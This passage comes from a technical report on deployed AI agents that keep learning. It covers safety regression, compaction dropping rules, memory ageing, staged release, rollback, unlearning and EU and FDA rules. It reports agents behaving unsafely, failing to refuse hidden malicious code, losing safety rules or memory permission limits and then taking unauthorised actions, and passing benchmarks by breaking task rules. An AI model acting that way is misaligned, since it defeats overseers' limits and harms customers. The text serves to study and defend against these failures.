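For tools, the team gave 25 pairs of tasks to agents based on eight models. The agent could create a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, where security mattered more. The agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In about half of those, the tool had a weakness, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. These figures lack a comparison with agents that write new code for each task, which might be just as insecure.

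The agents were worse at judging other people's code. They refused at most 7.3% of 371 samples that contained hidden malicious code. When instructed to assess safety first, the two models with reported results refused about 69%.

Training the weights reduced safety more gradually. Every model that trained on tasks it had generated became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. For one model, additional safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

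These are 2025 models, and newer ones may hold up better. The added instructions had limited success, but they were very simple, and something stronger might work. Still, the results are good evidence that a rising task score doesn't guarantee stable safety behaviour, much as good test results didn't reveal the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

After every update, a separate safety test would give the agent a fixed set of harmful requests, along with legitimate requests that look similar, so that the agent can't pass by refusing everything. The team should compare the results with those of both the original agent and the previous version, because small losses can add up across updates. The learner should not have access to the test.

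A few dozen requests would be enough to reveal a fall like the one from 99.4% to 54.4%, but detecting rare failures takes far more. If the agent passes all $n$ cases, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still about $3/n$, so 300 passes can only rule out rates above roughly 1%. With direct learning, one highly rated refund could change the agent's behaviour between two monthly tests, so it makes sense to test a copy of the live memory much more often than that.

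### Rules lost in summaries

An agent can also lose a safety rule without learning anything harmful. When a long run fills the model's context window, the harness usually has a model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. Compaction happens within a run, so it isn't learning in the sense used here, but a system that consolidates its memory between runs also replaces detailed text with a shorter version.

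In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied compaction in OpenCode, an open-source programming agent. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild an existing program without copying it, using the internet, or wrapping the original in new code. These three rules appear only in the first message. On average, the summary from the first compaction left out about one rule, and about two were missing after the tenth.

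The task scores barely reflected this. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, they were similar whether the harness compacted the context early and often or late and rarely. Salle and colleagues explain that the agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules exist only in its context. In real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to avoid roughly six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build.

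Stored corrections may be similarly fragile. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) found that 36.3% of corrections to an agent's procedures survived three rounds of compaction, compared with 62.0% of general knowledge. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a 60% loss of stored facts. When systems consolidate memory, they can also lose the limits on what a memory permits. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In those tests, a label recording each memory's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

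For the shop, such a loss could turn "refund up to $100, and ask a manager above that" into "refund customers who complain". The second version might even score higher at an ordinary gate, because more customers would leave satisfied. Similarly, an agent that copied the original program would pass more of the benchmark's tests.

The harness can keep important rules outside the summary and insert them word for word each time. A program can then check that every rule is still present. To check behaviour as well, the team needs test cases where breaking the rule is the easiest way to succeed, such as a customer who demands $150 and threatens a bad review. Both checks are especially important for an agent that rewrites its own notes directly, because nobody compares the new notes with the old ones before the agent uses them.

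### How deployed agents age

Memory can also become less reliable simply because it grows. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built AgingBench to measure this. They fed ten memory systems simulated conversations over 50 sessions and asked questions at ten points along the way. The model's weights stayed fixed, except in runs where the team replaced the model on purpose. The benchmark separates four problems:

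- Compression, where writing or rewriting the memory drops a fact.
- Interference, where similar entries crowd out the right one.
- Revision, where a value has changed but the agent gives the old one.
- Maintenance, where an event such as a change of model removes facts the memory held.

No design was best at everything, as three of the systems running on GPT-6 Luna show:

| Memory | Facts lost | Accuracy lost to interference | Outdated answers after a change | Extra facts lost after a change of model |
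|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history with a search tool | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| A summary that the model keeps rewriting | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |

Keeping everything in memory preserves the facts but makes the correct, current one harder to find. Even upgrading to a newer model can make a memory lose facts. When Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 in one self-rewriting memory, the share of stored facts that the memory kept was 64 percentage points lower than it would have been without the switch.

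These errors are easy to overlook. In the full-history system, the agent rarely said that it didn't know, and it increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. If both people are customers of the same shop, the answer also leaks private information. Zhu and colleagues caution that they asked for short answers, which discouraged the agent from admitting uncertainty. But the agents did even worse when they needed a remembered fact for a task but weren't asked for it directly, such as when writing an email to "my gym". They asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of the wrong replies.

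AgingBench measures whether agents remember facts, not whether they behave safely. The two overlap when the fact is an allergy or a spending limit.

The benchmark also helps to locate a fault. The team measures accuracy three times: with the agent working normally ($A_1$), with a perfect search of its stored memory ($A_2$), and with the relevant passages from the original conversations ($A_3$). The errors then divide into

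$$\underbrace{A_2 - A_1}_{\text{search}}, \qquad \underbrace{A_3 - A_2}_{\text{storage}}, \qquad \underbrace{1 - A_3}_{\text{use of the evidence}}.$$

For example, if the three scores were 50%, 80% and 95%, search would account for 30 points of error, storage for 15 and use of the evidence for 5. Improving search would then help more than improving the summariser.

A test on release day can't detect ageing, because the memory is still small then. The team has to repeat the same questions as the memory grows, and test on a copy before changing the model that maintains the memory.

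## Releasing, undoing and regulating learned changes

An acceptance test runs a candidate on stored or simulated cases, which may not show how it behaves when live customers reply, tools slow down at busy times, and other software acts on its output. Releasing a change gradually, as AWS recommends, therefore makes sense, so that an unexpected fault reaches few people before the team withdraws the change.

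*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes three kinds of staged release:

1. Shadow running. The new version processes live requests next to the old one. The team logs its answers but doesn't show them to users.
2. Canary release. A small share of traffic goes to the new version, and the team compares its quality, latency and cost with the old version's.
3. A/B test. The team compares the two versions' effects on the business, such as repeat orders.

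A limited rollout sends a small share of traffic to the new version first, then all of it if there are no problems. For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic, watching latency, errors and user feedback for 24–48 hours, and rolling back immediately if quality drops. Software can trigger the rollback, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests triggers such as an alert about leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool calls. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting the stopping criteria before a limited rollout begins, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

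### Faults that appear only on release

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested staged release on simulated robots that handle objects, upgrading the robots' skills over six rounds. Without checks, the robots completed 72.9% of tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With checks, they completed 67.4% of tasks and no unsafe version went live. Shadow running also caught regressions that isolated tests had missed (Qin and colleagues put the share at 40%). The team tested its own system in simulation, so these figures may not carry over to customer support.

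Shadow running works less well for an agent that talks to people and changes records. The shadow agent can't be allowed to cancel orders, so its tool calls need simulated results. Customers also see only the old agent's answers, so once the two agents' answers differ, the customer's later messages don't show how she would have responded to the shadow agent. If the old retail agent says a late cancellation is free and the shadow agent would have quoted the $5 fee, the team can't learn whether the customer would have accepted the fee, argued, or persuaded the shadow agent to drop it.

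A canary release does show this. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) lists other faults that can get past a benchmark, including failures under production load and unexpected interactions with tools. If both versions write to the same memory, notes from the canary reach customers of the old version. The comparison then understates the difference between the versions, and withdrawing the canary leaves its notes behind. Giving the canary its own copy of the memory avoids both problems.

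A canary release is better at limiting damage than at detecting it. Suppose the shop has 2,000 conversations a day, 1% of them about late cancellations, and the candidate gets every one of those wrong. A full release would produce about 40 wrong promises in two days. A canary with 5% of traffic would handle 200 conversations over the same two days and make about two wrong promises. But it would have a 13% chance of receiving no late cancellations at all, and two bad conversations in 200 would barely affect the overall scores. If 5% of customers normally complain, the canary's complaint rate would have to reach about 8% to stand out from random variation. Customers who were given wrong promises might also not complain until they see the refund, perhaps a week later. The team would do better to inspect the canary's late cancellations directly and to keep monitoring for longer than customers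 usually take to react.

The result of the comparison can also depend on when it is run. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that user requests can shift during the comparison, and that the same shift may have corrupted the data used to build the new version. Running both versions at once keeps the comparison between them fair, but a result from a sale week may still not hold in an ordinary week.

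Canary releases are hard to use with some forms of learning. A personal agent has only one user, so an update can't be tried on a small share of users first. For Composer, which trains in five-hour cycles, a 48-hour canary would last longer than nine cycles. If only 5% of traffic went to the new version, the on-policy data for the next update would arrive at a twentieth of the usual rate. Frequent weight updates therefore depend more on tests before release.

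### Agents in the middle of a task

An update can arrive while an agent is in the middle of a task. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic handled this in Claude Research, where a lead agent delegates searches to several others. Anthropic ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually shifted traffic to the new one, so that tasks already under way could continue.

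Letting a task finish on the old version keeps the conversation consistent. If the retail agent has just promised free cancellation and a new version takes over, the new version may quote a fee. But the old version will keep making the mistake that prompted the update, for days if its tasks last that long. For a serious fault, it's usually better to interrupt the task and hand the customer to a person.

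Long-running agents need a way to change versions during their work. *Argus* (2026) divides a long project into missions and switches versions only between them. The new version starts from a saved file with the current state, evidence, open questions and next step, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the work from the old conversation.

*BOXBOX* (2026) lets an agent switch to a new version of its program during a task. The agent requests a review of its program, and a supervising program pauses the agent's decisions while the review runs. If the review produces a new version, the supervisor checks that it can load and take over the existing context, then hands over the conversation and the open terminal session. The reviewer can leave a note on how to use the new features. Other processes keep running during the pause, so the situation may have changed when the agent resumes, for example because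 a shop has shipped the order.

### What a rollback restores

Rollback works differently for each kind of update, because some changes leave more behind than others.

| What changed | What the team can restore | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or workflow | The earlier text or sequence of steps, exactly | Memories that the agent wrote under the bad version |
| Skill | The earlier version, exactly | Traces of runs that followed the bad skill, which could support new lessons |
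| Memory | A saved copy from before the bad note, or the current memory without that note | Later lessons based on the bad note, if the team removes only the note |
| Code | The earlier program | Files or records in a format that the earlier program can't read |
| Weights | An earlier checkpoint | Stored conversations and memories from the bad version |

Even an exact copy of an earlier version may behave differently if something around it has changed. An old prompt might name a tool that no longer exists, or suit a model that the team has since replaced. *Reshaping the SDLC* therefore treats the whole deployed configuration as the unit of rollback. Yan and colleagues, who developed AReaL 2.0, want a version number on every prompt, tool description, memory item and model checkpoint. They also want rollback to be one of the learning system's ordinary options, like patching a skill or changing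 nothing.

Memory is the hardest kind of learned change to undo because lessons can build on each other. Suppose the agent stores a bad note on Monday and adds 300 more notes by Friday, when the team discovers the mistake. Restoring a copy from before the bad note loses all 300. Deleting only the bad note leaves any lessons the agent drew from it, such as "offer free cancellation to customers who complain about delivery".

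A record of which notes each run loaded would help the team find these descendants. If the bad note was loaded in 3% of the runs that produced lessons, about nine of the 300 notes would need checking, plus any notes from runs that had loaded those nine. This works only when each run loads just part of the agent's memory. In the best DeepSeek configuration in IBM's study, every run received every guideline, so all 300 notes would count as descendants. In that case, the team could restore Monday's copy and extract lessons again from the later traces, leaving out runs that the bad note had visibly influenced. That takes more model calls, but it keeps some of the week's learning.

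When a team rolls back a model's weights to remove a fault, the number of updates it loses depends on how quickly it noticed the fault. If the model trains continuously in five-hour cycles and the fault entered 30 days ago, returning to the last good checkpoint discards 144 updates.

A rollback can also fail. In the robot simulations, it succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after an upgrade. Before activating a new version, Qin and colleagues check whether the rollback and emergency-stop procedures will still work with it. That check is especially useful for agents that edit their own code, because a new version could convert a database that the old version needs.

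As Lonkar notes, a rollback doesn't undo actions taken outside the system. If 40 customers have received a wrong promise, the shop has to find those conversations and decide whether to honour the promises, which would cost $200 in fees. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends recording the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy in every trace, and the shop could search those records for the affected customers. The shop could also hold refunds from a canary version for an hour, though this would delay correct refunds too.

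### Deleting what an agent learned from one person

A customer may ask a company to delete her data after the agent has learned from it. In Zep's service, as Chalef and colleagues describe it, deleting a trace immediately withdraws every skill that cites it. The service then schedules a repair of each affected skill, while a separate job removes the deleted content. The service uses the citations to identify the skills that depended on her conversation.

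Withdrawing first is the cautious choice, but it interrupts a skill that many other traces may support. If a skill cites 20 customers' traces and each customer has a 1% chance of requesting deletion in a month, the skill has an 18% chance of at least one interruption that month, compared with 1% for a skill with a single source. Until the repair finishes, the retail agent might go back to promising free cancellation. For important skills, a team could have a replacement ready that was written from company policy alone. The team should also search places the citations don't cover, such as ordinary memory notes and the traces of later runs.

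Model weights don't record which training data shaped them. The strictest standard for removing data, often called exact unlearning, requires the resulting model to look like one that never trained on that data. Retraining from the beginning without the data meets this standard but takes a lot of compute. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less retraining. It divides the data among several separately trained models, so that a deletion affects only one of them. This is awkward for large language models because a company would have to train and run several.

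Guo and colleagues (2020) defined a slightly looser standard. Let $A$ be the training method, $D$ the data, $x$ the part to delete, and $U$ the removal method. For every set $T$ of possible models, they require

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P\big(U(A(D), D, x) \in T\big)}{P\big(A(D \setminus x) \in T\big)} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, an observer can hardly distinguish the treated model from one never trained on $x$. Guo and colleagues gave a method with this guarantee for linear models, which are far simpler than language models.

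For language models, companies can instead train the model to stop producing the information. A model that no longer repeats an address may still contain it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether someone can recover private information after such training. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to make the removal auditable.

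Training on live use makes exact removal even harder. Suppose a customer's conversations influenced version 10 of a model, and versions 11 to 50 learned from users' reactions to the versions before them. If the company went back to version 9 and retrained without her data, it would have to collect new records of users' reactions, because the later ones are reactions to models her data helped shape.

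Controlling what goes into the training data is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model. Yan and colleagues want each trace labeled with its retention period, its legal basis and whether the company may train on it. They also want redaction and access checks before the trace enters a learning queue. For a personal agent, a company could also train a separate adapter on one user's data, then delete the adapter when the user leaves. Other users wouldn't benefit from what the adapter had learned, but the company wouldn't need to remove anything from the shared model.

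### How EU law treats systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for systems that continue to learn after release, but only if they are high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so an agent that ranks job applications is a better example.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hiring agent launched before December 2027 could therefore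 become subject to the rules because of what it learns later. The provision sets no threshold for how much learned change counts as significant.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page says that developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. Suppose recruiters interview only the applicants that the agent ranks highest, and the agent then learns from who gets hired. Low-ranked applicants can't be hired, so the records appear to confirm the ranking. The article requires appropriate mitigation but doesn't prescribe a specific method. The company could, for example, have recruiters assess a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the scores.

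A substantial modification to a system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. If a system continues to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. The Omnibus replaced another paragraph of the article and left this rule in place. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the first assessment must have covered the planned changes. Under the recital, a change of intended purpose requires a new assessment, and other modifications, such as a change of software architecture, may also require one.

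How much work a new assessment takes depends on the product. Providers of hiring systems carry out the assessment themselves, so most of the work is testing and documentation. Providers of regulated products follow the procedures in the laws for those products, which may involve an outside assessor.

### The US plan for medical devices

US law has a similar arrangement for medical devices, which Congress added to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each one. Under FDA guidance, the plan should contain a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

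The examples below are hypothetical, and a regulator could reach a different view on the details.

| Learned change | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hiring agent revises a skill for reading CVs, within limits that the first assessment covered | Fits an EU plan | The purpose stays the same, and the provider described and assessed this kind of change |
| The hiring agent retrains monthly on new applications, and its accuracy and differences between groups stay within documented limits | Fits an EU plan | The provider set the method and the permitted results in advance |
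| The hiring agent starts recommending which current employees to dismiss | New EU assessment | The intended purpose has changed |
| The hiring agent rewrites the program that controls its tools and approvals | Probably a new EU assessment | The software architecture has changed in a way that may affect compliance |
| Software that flags possible strokes on brain scans retrains for another make of scanner, as its plan describes | Fits a US plan | The FDA has already authorised the change and the test for it |
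| The same software starts flagging tumours | New US submission | The device has a new medical purpose |

Controlled learning fits such a plan fairly well, because a team can state which parts may change, which tests each candidate must pass, and when to roll back. The assessed version can serve as the fixed reference for those tests.

Direct learning is harder to plan because nobody knows in advance what the agent will write. A provider might try to limit the plan to a narrow type of note, such as a recruiter's preferred length for summaries, and test the system with many examples before release. But the same memory could store a preference for graduates of two particular universities, so the plan would have to explain how the system keeps such notes out.
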